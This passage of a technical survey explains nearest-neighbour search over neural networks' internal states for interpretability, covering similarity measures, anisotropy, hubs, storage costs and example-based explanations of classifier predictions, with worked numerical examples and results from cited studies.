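Most surprisingly, a network trained on pictures without people matched other faces when given a face as the query. A researcher who knew how the network had been trained would have had little reason to build a labelled dataset of faces for it. Similar shapes and colours could produce the same matches, so the result doesn't show that the network has a concept specific to faces. Ulrich and Fong describe their tool as qualitative and recommend following it up with measurements.

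### Describing image patches with text

The query and the corpus can be different kinds of input. Many models that answer questions about pictures convert each image patch into a vector and pass it to a language model as if it were a word. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak et al., 2026) uses the states at these patches to search stored states from 2.99 million picture captions. For example, the state at a patch showing a church tower may be closest to the state at "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

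A language model judged whether at least one of the five nearest words described the patch, something related to it or something elsewhere in the picture. Its judgments agreed reasonably well with people's on 1,020 test cases. On average across 15 models and all the layers studied, 68% of patches had at least one such word. The figures were 32% and 24% for two older methods, which compare states with the fixed vectors for words at the model's input or output. The older methods therefore made these states look much less interpretable than they were, because their reference vectors lacked context.

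The search also covered several layers at once. Unexpectedly, patches that had just entered the language model were often closest to text states from the middle layers, around layers 8 to 16, rather than from the first. Comparing only matching layers would have missed this. Krojer and colleagues caution that their choice of captions may influence the results and that they did not study whether the states they describe affect the model's answers.

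### Storage and search time

The space needed for stored states is the product of the numbers of tokens, coordinates per state, layers, kinds of state and bytes per number. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of 1,500 tokens in a model with 80 layers and 8,192 coordinates per state. At two bytes per number, one kind of state takes up about 1.97 GB. A million tokens would need about 1.3 TB for all the layers, but only 16 GB for one layer.

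Most searches therefore store only one layer or a selection of layers. Ulrich and Fong use about 9.3 GB to store one late layer of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, for 100,000 pictures. Their tool searches 50,000 pictures in 0.26 seconds when the stored states fit in a graphics processor's memory. Krojer and colleagues store eight layers in about 26 GB. Building the collection took about 13 hours per language model, and searching it took 29 milliseconds per picture. With a random 1% of the stored states, 67.3% of patches were still interpretable, compared with 71.6% with the full collection, but having fewer captions makes the descriptions less precise.

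Training new networks on stored states needs much more space. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for such training, typically needs several terabytes, though compressing the states to eight bits per number reduces this by a factor of up to 3.6. Google DeepMind (2024) saved about 20 pebibytes of states to train the first Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders. The company stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce the larger collection in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025).

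*DeepEverest* (He, Daum and colleagues, 2021) addresses the harder problem of letting an analyst query any layer without storing everything. Storing all of ResNet50's states for 10,000 pictures took 1.35 TB. With nothing stored, a single query took 121.6 seconds, of which 121.4 were spent running the network on the pictures. Comparing states faster would therefore save almost no time, so the only way to speed up such a query is to run the network on fewer pictures.

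DeepEverest retrieves similar internal states using a rough index. For each neuron, it sorts the pictures by the neuron's activation and divides them into groups of equal size. It stores each picture's group and each group's highest and lowest activations, but discards the pictures' individual activations. With eight groups, a picture's entry for each neuron takes three bits instead of the usual 32.

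The following example has six pictures, two neurons (A and B) and two groups per neuron. The query is picture 1, and the distance between two pictures is the sum of their differences on A and B.

| Picture | A | Group for A | B | Group for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (query) | 9 | high | 8 | high |
| 2 | 8 | high | 9 | high |
| 3 | 5 | high | 2 | low |
| 4 | 3 | low | 4 | high |
| 5 | 2 | low | 3 | low |
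| 6 | 1 | low | 1 | low |

The system runs the network on picture 1, the query, and finds that it is in the high group for both neurons. It then runs the network on pictures 2, 3 and 4, the others in those groups. Their distances from the query are 2, 10 and 10, so picture 2 is the nearest so far. The two remaining pictures are in the low group for both neurons. Their values can be no higher than 5 on A and 4 on B, the lowest values in the high groups, so they differ from the query by at least 4 on each neuron and at least 8 in total. Neither can be nearer than picture 2, so the search stops without running the network on them. If the nearest picture had been further away than 8, the system would have searched the next groups and calculated a new limit.

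DeepEverest always returns the same answer as a full search. It answered queries up to 63.5 times as fast as running the network on all the pictures, while using at most 20% of the space needed to store every state. It can also build the index for each layer when someone first queries that layer, so an analyst doesn't have to process layers that nobody uses.

The gains shrink as the query includes more neurons. In one late layer of a smaller image classifier, with 64 groups per neuron, the system had to run the network on 159 of 10,000 pictures for a query on one neuron, 618 for three and 2,227 for ten. He and colleagues attribute this to distances becoming more alike as the number of coordinates grows, which makes pictures harder to rule out. The method therefore best suits questions about a few neurons and would probably save little computation in a search over whole states with hundreds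 or thousands of coordinates.

To compare whole states, Balasubramanian and Feizi store 26 million token states from one layer, each with a short stretch of the surrounding text, and search them with an approximate index. The index links similar states, so a search can follow the links instead of checking every state. Most of the index stays on disk, which lets it fit on a single machine. Unlike DeepEverest, it can miss some of the true nearest neighbours.

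## What makes two internal states count as similar

Even an exact search depends on a definition of "near", which the analyst has to choose because a language model never compares states from different texts. As Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) explain in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, the model compares its final state with a vector for each token in its vocabulary to predict the next token, and its attention step compares vectors from the same text.

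### Three measures

Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance. The inner product multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. Cosine similarity divides the inner product by the lengths of both states, which leaves only the angle between them:

$$\|q - r\| = \sqrt{\sum_i (q_i - r_i)^2}, \qquad q \cdot r = \sum_i q_i r_i, \qquad \cos(q, r) = \frac{q \cdot r}{\|q\|\,\|r\|}$$

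For the query (2, 2), each measure puts a different stored state first:

| Stored state | Euclidean distance | Inner product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 2.12 | 2 | **1.00** |
| (2, 1) | **1.00** | 6 | 0.95 |
| (6, 2) | 4.00 | **16** | 0.89 |

The state (0.5, 0.5) points in exactly the same direction as the query but is much shorter, which cosine ignores. The state (6, 2) has the highest inner product mainly because it is long. The measures are related by

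$$\|q - r\|^2 = \|q\|^2 + \|r\|^2 - 2\, q \cdot r$$

If all the stored states have the same length, only the last term varies, and all three measures give the same ranking. The rankings can differ when the lengths do, so choosing a measure partly means deciding whether length should count.

In *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, Chen and Shah (2018) recommend looking at the neighbours behind wrong predictions to find out whether the similarity measure is a bad one. An exploratory search has no right answers to check against, so a bad measure is harder to notice. Odd-looking neighbours don't prove that the measure is bad, because a network's similarities can differ from a person's.

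### When all states point the same way

In most language models, two states chosen at random have a high cosine similarity because the states crowd into a narrow cone instead of spreading out in all directions. Researchers call this anisotropy. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports that random pairs of states have an average cosine of 0.86 in a small model, BLOOM-560M, and 0.99 in the more recent Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B.

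The cosine similarity between unrelated texts can depend on which vector the analyst takes from the model. *Lost in State Space* (2026) examines Mamba, a type of language model that carries a running state through the text instead of using attention. The final states for ten sentences about unrelated subjects, including cats, quantum mechanics and pizza, had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. Averaging the model's outputs over all the tokens in each sentence instead gave 0.453.

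A large component shared by all states can change which stored state ranks as the query's nearest neighbour. Suppose the corpus mean is (10, 0, 0) and the query is (10, 1, 0). The stored state (10, 3, 0) is the better match, because it has more of the property that distinguishes the query from the rest of the corpus. Another stored state, (10, 0, 0.5), is generic and lacks that property.

| Stored state | Raw cosine | Euclidean distance | After subtracting the mean | Cosine after subtraction |
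|---|---|---|---|---|
| True relative (10, 3, 0) | 0.982 | 2.00 | (0, 3, 0) | 1 |
| Generic state (10, 0, 0.5) | 0.994 | 1.12 | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0 |

With the mean subtracted, the query is (0, 1, 0), which points the same way as its relative and at right angles to the generic state. Raw cosine ranks them the other way round. If two states share a component of size $c$, at right angles to their remaining parts $u$ and $v$, and $c$ is much larger than those parts, then

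$$\cos \approx 1 - \frac{\|u - v\|^2}{2c^2}$$

When states share a large component, raw cosine ranks them almost the same way as Euclidean distance. Subtracting the mean state makes cosine compare the directions in which states differ from it. The subtraction doesn't change Euclidean distances, because it moves every state by the same amount, so a Euclidean search would still return the generic state first.

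Nearest neighbours can still be informative in a highly anisotropic model, where even random pairs have high cosines, at least when averaged over thousands of tokens. Holmström and colleagues compared four measures of how far 21 models share representations between languages. One of them is how often a token's five nearest neighbours come from other languages. It had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how well models fine-tuned on English tasks did in other languages, and was the only one whose association survived controls for model size and family. CKA, which measures whether items that are similar in one set of states are also similar in another, showed no association. These averaged results are weaker support for trusting any single list of neighbours.

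### A few coordinates can decide the ranking

*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) splits the cosine between two states $q$ and $r$ into one term per coordinate, $q_i r_i / (\|q\|\,\|r\|)$. In two late layers of the language model XLNet, one of the 768 coordinates contributed at least 99% of the average cosine between random tokens. In the final layer, the coordinate that contributed most had an average value of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08.

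A coordinate that is large but constant would raise all the cosines without determining which pairs score highest. To test whether large coordinates also affect the ranking, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the coordinate that contributed most to the cosines and checked how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. The new cosines explained 99.9% of the variance in the old ones at the input to BERT but only 4.6% at layer 11, so which pairs counted as similar at that layer depended almost entirely on one coordinate. Euclidean distance had much the same problem.

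When the researchers set single coordinates to zero, the largest changes in the models' predictions generally came from coordinates other than these "rogue dimensions." The rogue dimensions correlated strongly with a word's position in the text and with punctuation. A search that relies on them may accurately reflect where the states lie but poorly reflect what the model uses. Newer models can have the same problem. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) cites research on large language models in which single coordinates reached values in the thousands.

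Timkey and van Schijndel's remedy is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Cosine similarities then agreed better with people's judgments of word similarity, and the later layers no longer looked much worse than the earlier ones. But standardising gives every coordinate the same variance, so a coordinate that originally varied very little, perhaps only because of noise, counts as much as one that varied a lot.

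### What the corrections throw away

Subtracting the mean is the mildest correction, but the mean depends on the corpus. In the example above, suppose the corpus contained more items with the query's property, so that its mean was (10, 2, 0). The query would become (0, −1, 0) and its relative (0, 1, 0), with a cosine of −1. The generic state would become (0, −2, 0.5), with a cosine of 0.97, and would rank first again. The network and the three states would be unchanged, but the query would now have less of the property than average instead of more.

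Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, went further. They worked with fixed word vectors, which give each word one vector whatever its context, and found that the mean was between a sixth and a half as long as a typical vector. Even after they subtracted it, a few directions accounted for much of the remaining variation. Their method finds these directions by PCA and removes them too. If the rows of $U$ are the top $k$ principal components, the corrected state is

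$$v' = Pv, \qquad P = I - U^\top U$$

where $v$ is the state after subtracting the mean and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Mu and Viswanath suggest removing about one direction for every hundred coordinates, or three for vectors with 300 coordinates. The correction improved agreement with human ratings of word similarity in 13 of 14 comparisons, mostly by a few points or less. The exception was a drop from 77.0 to 74.4. Balasubramanian and Feizi use both steps in their search, subtracting the corpus mean from the stored states and removing top components from each query.

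In the same example, the correction can also remove the property that the query and its relative share. If the corpus varies most along the second coordinate, then $U$ = (0, 1, 0), and the correction turns both vectors into (0, 0, 0), which leaves their cosine undefined.

The top two directions in the word vectors largely reflected how common each word was. *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) justifies removing them on the usual grounds that word frequency arguably has nothing to do with meaning. This makes sense when the goal is to find words with similar meanings, but in a study of what a network represents, frequency could be one of the findings, and removing those directions first would hide it.

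High variance along a direction isn't a reliable guide to what the direction contains. In certain layers of Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B, Holmström and colleagues found that two directions accounted for 98% of the variance, but the information about which language a text was in lay mostly outside them. Removing those two directions would therefore help a search by language, while keeping only the top components, a common way to save space, would ruin it.

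*Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) defines whitening as a transformation that produces uncorrelated components, each with a variance of 1. If the states have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another, then after whitening, a difference of 0.1 along the second counts as much as a difference of 10 along the first. This can reveal a faint concept that larger ones had obscured, but it also amplifies noise and discards information about which differences were large.

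Filtering out function words, such as articles and prepositions, can remove matches that the search is meant to find. Many standard lists of function words include "not", so filtering with one would remove the most obvious matches from a search for negation.

None of these corrections is right for every question, so it is safer to run a search with and without them. A match that appears in both searches doesn't depend on the correction. A match that appears only with the correction may still be real, as in the first version of the example.

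### Hubs

Some stored items are neighbours of a great many queries, including unrelated ones. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, call these items hubs and identify them by a high $N_k(x)$, the number of other items that have $x$ among their $k$ nearest neighbours. The average of $N_k$ is always $k$, but the counts can be very uneven.

Among the five points A (3, 0), B (0, 3), C (−3, 0), D (0, −3) and E (0.1, 0) in a plane, E is the nearest neighbour of all the others, and its own nearest neighbour is A. So $N_1$, the number of points that have a given point as their nearest neighbour, is 4 for E, 1 for A and 0 for the rest. A point in a plane can be the nearest neighbour of at most six others, but this limit rises steeply with the number of dimensions.

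Hubs form because distances in high dimensions become more alike, both between points and from each point to the centre of the data. A point slightly closer to the centre is slightly closer to almost every other point, and when all distances are nearly equal, that is enough to put it on many nearest-neighbour lists. Radovanović and colleagues generated 10,000 random points and calculated the skewness of $N_5$, which is 0 if the counts are spread symmetrically. For normally distributed points, the skewness was 0.1 in 3 dimensions, 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100. They also found hubs in most of 50 real datasets, where the hubs tended to lie near the centres of clusters rather than the centre of the whole dataset.

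Nielsen and colleagues looked for hubs among the internal states of five language models. They took 50,000 text fragments and recorded the final-layer state at the last token of each. They called a fragment a hub if it was among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others, which is ten times the average. The table gives results for fragments from a mixed collection of texts. Scaling the states to equal length gives the same ranking as cosine similarity.

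| Model | Hubs, Euclidean distance | Highest count | Hubs, states scaled to equal length | Highest count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 404 | 887 | 156 | 455 |
| Mistral | 292 | 2,723 | 201 | 596 |
| OPT | 181 | 700 | 180 | 707 |
| Llama 3 | 85 | 279 | 34 | 164 |
| OLMo | 41 | 220 | 41 | 220 |

With Euclidean distance, Pythia's 404 hubs make up 0.8% of the fragments but fill about 15% of the places in the neighbour lists. With cosine, its 156 hubs fill about 4%. Nielsen and colleagues found that hubs often appeared next to fragments with unrelated meanings, and recommend correcting for them.

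An analyst can detect hubs before starting a search. With 50,000 stored states, running 1,000 random queries and keeping ten results for each gives 10,000 results, so an average item should appear 0.2 times. An item that appears 20 times is almost certainly a hub, and the analyst learns little about a query from finding it in a later search. The analyst can also keep only mutual neighbours. In the five-point example, E is on every other point's list, but only A is on E's, so E would be kept only as a neighbour of A. Keeping every item within a fixed distance of the query, rather than a fixed number of items, also avoids the problem, though some queries will then return nothing.

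Some hubs are legitimate. When Nielsen and colleagues used a model's prediction probabilities to compare its states with vocabulary items, the hubs were common tokens such as "the" and the comma, which are often good guesses. Pythia was right 39% of the time when its top prediction was a hub, and 28% otherwise. A hub near the centre of a cluster might likewise be a typical member of it, so hubs are worth reading before they are discarded.

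### The same search in another layer or corpus

The choice of layer affects what information the states contain, as in Hoover and colleagues' search for a hidden verb. It also affects how well a similarity measure works, because a few coordinates dominate cosine similarity in later layers but not in early ones. If a state's neighbours change from one layer to the next, the cause may therefore be the network's processing or the measure. Repeating the comparison with standardised states helps to separate the two.

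Changing the corpus can completely change what a result appears to mean. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. The top sentences among Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date, and in novels they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each list alone would have supported a clear and confident label for the neuron.

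Neuron 221 was not unusual, since neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four corpora. Annotators looked at the top ten sentences for 25 neurons and for 33 random directions in the space of states, along with 29 random sets of sentences. They didn't know which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random sets.

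Bolukbasi and colleagues found that random directions produced coherent lists of top sentences as often as neurons did. They think this happens because each corpus occupies its own region of the space, and sentences that are close together in a region tend to resemble one another. The top sentences in any direction often come from one neighbourhood, so they look alike even if the direction has no consistent meaning elsewhere. This supports the basic assumption of query-by-example, that nearby states belong to similar inputs, but it makes a coherent list weak evidence that a direction represents a general concept.

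Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing interpretations on several datasets. For query-by-example search, this means running the same query on different kinds of corpora and checking whether the neighbours still share the supposed property. Directions that are consistent across datasets exist but are rare. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether the frequency of common words rose or fell steadily across each neuron's activation range. It did so for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single corpus, but for only 1.9% in all four corpora.

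### Comparing shifts instead of states

The measures so far compare everything in a state at once. LeVi, David and Fomin (2026), in *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry*, use an instruction to select what counts. They place the same instruction $Q$ before every input $p$, record the model's state at the last token, and subtract the state for the input alone:

$$\Delta^Q(p) = m(Q \,\|\, p) - m(p)$$

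Here $m$ is the final-layer state and $Q \,\|\, p$ is the instruction followed by the input. Unlike subtracting the corpus mean, which removes the same vector from every state, this method removes a different vector for each input and leaves the change that the instruction causes.

LeVi and colleagues tested whether similarity could identify useful training data for a classifier that detects prompt injections, which are texts written to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. They used 18 datasets and an instruction that asked the model whether a text was malicious. In each of 50 trials, they started with ten training datasets and one test dataset, and had to pick which of six others would improve the classifier most. The cosine between the datasets' average ordinary states had a rank correlation of only 0.03 with the classifier's performance. The correlation was 0.37 when they instead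 used the shifts that the instruction caused.

Similarity based on these shifts chose the best dataset first in 18 of 19 trials (94.7%), compared with 16.7% for guessing. The other 31 trials couldn't be used because the method needs separate averages for texts the model judged malicious and benign, and some datasets didn't contain both kinds. The winning method combined three scores, only one of which used the shift defined above. LeVi and colleagues chose it from many combinations by its results on the same 19 trials, and they warn that its measured accuracy may be too high.

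Over all 50 trials, the best combination gave the right answer 62% of the time. Comparing ordinary states by CKA instead of cosine gave the right answer 52% of the time, better than any other single score. The correlations also depend on the measure. With CKA, they were 0.19 for ordinary states and 0.18 for shifts, so the advantage of the shifts disappeared. When LeVi and colleagues used cosine but compared only the texts the model classified as benign, the correlation for ordinary states rose to 0.45, the highest in the study. Ordinary states therefore did poorly partly because of how they were compared.

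The experiment covered one task and one kind of classifier, and it compared averages for whole datasets rather than single states. Still, it suggests that an instruction could make a query less ambiguous by specifying which of an example's many properties should count. But the analyst then has to name the property in advance, so the method is less suited to finding an unanticipated concept.

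## Explaining a prediction by its nearest neighbours

A query can also focus on a classifier's prediction. If a network labels a photograph "basketball", an analyst can search for training photographs that produce similar internal states in the network and offer them as the reason for the label. A classifier's training examples have class labels, so the analyst can also count how many of these neighbours have the predicted label.

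### Neighbours at every layer

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, made this count at every layer. Their method leaves the network's weights alone and changes only how it arrives at a prediction:

1. Store the state of every training input at every layer, with its class label.
2. Run the new input through the network and, at each layer, find the $k$ training inputs with the most similar states. Papernot and McDaniel used cosine similarity and $k$ = 75.
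3. For each possible label, count the neighbours that have a different label and add up the counts from all the layers.
4. Compare the total with the totals for a calibration set, which consists of labelled inputs kept out of training.

If $\Omega_\lambda$ is the list of the neighbours' labels at layer $\lambda$, the total for input $x$ and label $j$ is

$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_\lambda |\{i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \ne j\}|$$

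The support for label $j$, written $p_j(x)$, is the share of calibration inputs whose total for their correct label is at least $\alpha(x, j)$. The method predicts the label with the most support. The prediction's credibility is that label's support, and its confidence is 1 minus the support for the runner-up.

Suppose a network has three layers and the search finds five neighbours at each:

| Layer | Neighbours labelled "cat" | Neighbours labelled "dog" |
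|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 |

The total is 3 for "cat" and 12 for "dog". Suppose ten calibration images have totals of 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9. Four of these are at least 3 and none reaches 12, so the method predicts "cat". Its confidence is 1 because "dog" has no support, but its credibility is only 0.4 because six of the ten calibration images had fewer neighbours that disagreed.

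On handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs, this method's accuracy was within 0.3 points of the original networks'. Credibility was most useful for inputs unlike the training data. When Papernot and McDaniel showed letters to the digit network, credibility averaged 6%, while the network's probability for its answer averaged 33%. For photographs of animals and objects shown to the house-number network, the figures were 15% and 52%. A plain list of neighbours doesn't show that an input is unlike the training data, because it always has $k$ entries, however far away they are.

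Papernot and McDaniel also examined the neighbours to see why a popular image classifier had labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". Other researchers had linked this label to skin colour. The ten nearest training images in the basketball class showed seven black players and three white ones, often with a similar-looking ball in the air. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the football, the prediction changed to "racket", and the nearest images in that class showed white tennis players, dressed in white, on green lawns. They concluded that both the ball and skin colour had contributed to the first prediction.

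The neighbours suggested that the ball was a cause of the prediction, and the cropping tested this. The evidence about skin colour is weaker. If about 70% of all the basketball images showed black players, a random draw from the class would also give about seven out of ten. The search was also limited to the predicted class, so every neighbour would show basketball, whatever the network had responded to.

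### Neighbour explanations for text

In *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) applied the method to text classifiers, again with almost no change in accuracy. On film reviews, one network scored 86.7% and its nearest-neighbour version 86.6%. They measured a word's importance by how much deleting it lowers conformity, their term for the share of neighbours with the predicted label. If deleting "charming" from a positive review lowers the share of positive neighbours from 90% to 60%, the word's importance is 0.3.

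With a fixed cut-off, this method highlighted an average of 3.65 words in reviews of about 20 words, compared with 5.79 for the same deletion test using the network's own probability. To test whether the methods accounted for context, Wallace and colleagues inserted "terribly" before words such as "impressive" in 66 positive examples, then ranked the words in each example from most negative to most positive. The average rank of "terribly" was 1.68 using the network's probability and 7.9 using conformity, so only the ranking by probability consistently placed it among the most negative words.

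The neighbours were useful for scoring words but not as explanations themselves. Wallace and colleagues report finding no human-interpretable examples among the neighbours for film reviews or sentence pairs. States can therefore separate classes well even when people cannot make sense of the neighbours.

Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, had more success with BERT. The model had to classify whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They standardised BERT's last-layer states and examined the neighbours of sentence pairs it misclassified. In one pair, the first sentence describes a man in a white and orange shirt jumping into the air, and the second states that his feet are off the ground. BERT predicted "contradiction". The nearest training pairs were contradictions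 that mentioned purple or black clothes, which suggested that BERT had learned to associate colours with contradiction. A separate method, which scores words by altering the input, also gave the colours a large weight.

BERT classified this pair correctly after training on extra examples, which people had made by editing existing ones just enough to change the right answer. But the neighbours of another pair, which BERT now wrongly called a contradiction, revealed a new problem: they were contradictions containing "not". Rajani and colleagues found the word in about 37% of the original training examples and 60% of the enlarged set. On pairs that contain a negation but whose second sentence follows from the first, BERT's accuracy was 10% lower than before the extra training.

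Researchers already knew that negation often signals contradiction in this dataset, but they did not expect a remedy for shortcuts to introduce one. This finding is a good candidate for the easiest grade of unanticipated concept, and the measured drop in accuracy is much stronger evidence than a list of similar sentences would be.

Nearest neighbours can also help find mislabelled training data. Rajani and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 10% of 1,666 training examples, then flagged a training example whenever it was the nearest neighbour of a validation example but its label differed from BERT's prediction. Of the flagged examples, 84% were mislabelled, and the method found 73% of all the mislabelled examples.

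### Writing a state as a mixture of others

A list of neighbours doesn't show how much each one contributes. Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, address this with SimplEx, which approximates the query's state $h$ by a weighted mixture of corpus states $h_c$:

$$\hat{h} = \sum_c w_c h_c, \qquad w_c \ge 0, \qquad \sum_c w_c = 1$$

The method chooses the weights that make the distance $\|h - \hat{h}\|$ as small as possible. Any distance left over is the residual.

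Suppose the corpus states are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the query is (1, 2). Weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 reproduce it exactly:

$$0.25\,(0,0) + 0.25\,(4,0) + 0.5\,(0,4) = (1,2)$$

The states (0, 0) and (0, 4) are equally far from the query, but the second has twice the weight. A state's weight therefore measures its share of the mixture rather than its closeness to the query.

SimplEx uses the last layer before the output, where the network's scores are a linear function of the state. The score of a mixture of corpus states is therefore the average of their scores, weighted the same way. For example, if the score is the first coordinate plus twice the second, the corpus states score 0, 4 and 8, and their mixture scores 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 5. This equals the query's own score, 1 + 2 × 2 = 5.

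No mixture reproduces the query (3, 3) exactly. Every mixture lies in the triangle formed by the three corpus states, and the nearest point in it is (2, 2), half of (4, 0) plus half of (0, 4). The residual is √2, or about 1.41, and the mixture's score is 6 instead of 9. A large residual shows that the corpus doesn't cover the case, without anyone having to name what is missing.

Crabbé and colleagues tested SimplEx on a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer and another that recognises handwritten digits. Mixtures of five corpus examples reproduced the networks' states and outputs almost perfectly. Averages of the $k$ nearest neighbours were less accurate and got worse as $k$ grew, because they included irrelevant examples.

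They also applied the cancer model, trained on American patients, to British patients, who were generally older and at earlier stages of the disease. Residuals measured against an American corpus identified the British patients better than nearest-neighbour methods did. For one British patient whom the model misclassified, the American corpus gave a reassuring explanation of very similar patients whom the model had classified correctly. With a British corpus, the patient given the most weight had also been misclassified.

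Even with a fixed corpus, the best mixture may not be unique. If the corpus states are the four corners of a square and the query is at its centre, either pair of opposite corners reproduces the query perfectly, so an analyst could see either of two entirely different sets of examples.

### Similar states and influence on training

Training examples whose states are similar to the query's did not necessarily cause the prediction. If the training set contains two copies of an example, both may have exactly the same state as the query, yet deleting one could change almost nothing because the other remains. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a search for training data that the model represents similarly to its output, and explicitly makes no claim about whether that data influenced the output. Showing influence would require estimating what the model would have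 done after training on different data.

The neighbours should at least depend on what the network learned. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) tested this by comparing the rankings from a trained network with those from an untrained one. Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance passed with last-layer states but failed with the joined states of all the hidden layers, because the two rankings were too similar. This may be a concern for Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, which also uses every layer, although it searches them separately.

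Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021) compared similarity with influence more directly in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*. Influence functions estimate how a prediction would change if one training example counted slightly more. Rankings of training examples by influence correlated only modestly with rankings by similarity. The researchers then removed each prediction's 50 or 500 highest-ranked examples, retrained the network and measured how far the probability of the original prediction fell. The table shows the average fall for 50 predictions per task.

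| How the removed examples were chosen | Film reviews, 50 removed | Film reviews, 500 removed | Sentence pairs, 50 removed | Sentence pairs, 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.028 | 0.540 | 0.102 | 0.266 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.072 | 0.430 | 0.088 | 0.306 |
| Influence functions | 0.054 | 0.526 | 0.042 | 0.407 |

Removing 500 neighbours had a large effect, comparable to removing the examples that influence functions ranked highest. Some of this effect may come from removing many examples of one class, which a random selection wouldn't do. Removing 50 had much smaller effects, and for film reviews, removing the nearest examples by Euclidean distance had no more effect than removing random ones. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think the handful of neighbours in a typical explanation caused the prediction.

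Rajani and colleagues ran a similar test for a whole dataset. They removed the 10% of training examples that appeared most often as neighbours, which would include any hubs. BERT's accuracy fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% when they removed the same number at random. These examples were important to the classifier overall, but the test doesn't show that any one prediction depended on its own neighbours.

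### Letting the neighbours decide

One way to make neighbours the real reason for a prediction is to use them to compute it. *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Boström and colleagues, 2025) does this with EBE-DNN, which finds the $k$ training examples whose states at one layer are most similar to the input's and predicts their most common label. Each neighbour has a weight of $1/k$ in the vote.

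The vote fully explains the new classifier's prediction, but the new classifier isn't the original network. Dong and colleagues compare the two by accuracy, which doesn't show how often they agree. Two classifiers that each classify 90% of images correctly can disagree on as many as 20%, if they make mistakes on different images. On handwritten digits, EBE-DNN was more accurate than the network at almost every layer, so the two must have given different answers for some images. For those images, the neighbours explain a prediction the network didn't make.

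The choice of layer mattered much more than the number of neighbours. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, EBE-DNN matched the network's accuracy at layers 16 and 19 but did much worse at layer 15. The explanations also changed with depth, so choosing a layer for its accuracy affects which explanation an analyst sees. For a blue car, the neighbours in early layers often shared its colours, those in middle layers also had similar bonnets and headlights, and some in the deepest layers had little in common with it beyond being vehicles.

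NN-kNN avoids the mismatch by building the comparison with stored examples into the network before training. Ye, Leake and colleagues (2025), in *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor*, give each stored example $c$ a learned weight $v_c$ and a learned radius $b_c$, which sets how far away an input can be and still activate it. The score for class $y$ is

$$s_y = \sum_{c \text{ in class } y} v_c\, \sigma^*(b_c - d_c)$$

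where $d_c$ is a distance from the input to the example, with learned weights for the coordinates, and $\sigma^*$ converts the difference into an activation between 0 and 1. The class with the highest score is the prediction. For "I loved looking at this movie", the most active example was "I loved this film", with an activation of 0.47.

On CIFAR-10, NN-kNN was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 68.9% for an ordinary network of similar design. When Ye and colleagues attached NN-kNN to the ordinary network's fixed states, accuracy fell to 58.5%, below the 64.7% that a plain nearest-neighbour vote scored on the same states. NN-kNN therefore works best when it learns its own states, so it is better suited to building a new classifier than to studying an existing one.

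Ye and colleagues had not yet tested whether people can tell from the most active examples why NN-kNN made a prediction.

### Studies with people

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people without special training to decide whether an image classifier had labelled pictures correctly. Participants saw each picture with the predicted label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw the three nearest training images from the predicted class, and others saw one of three kinds of heatmap. GradCAM and Extremal Perturbation use the classifier to mark important areas, while the third kind marks the most prominent object without using the classifier. The table gives average accuracy on everyday pictures from ImageNet and on pictures of 120 dog breeds.

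| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet (%) | Dog breeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Prominent-object heatmap | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.08 | 57.20 |

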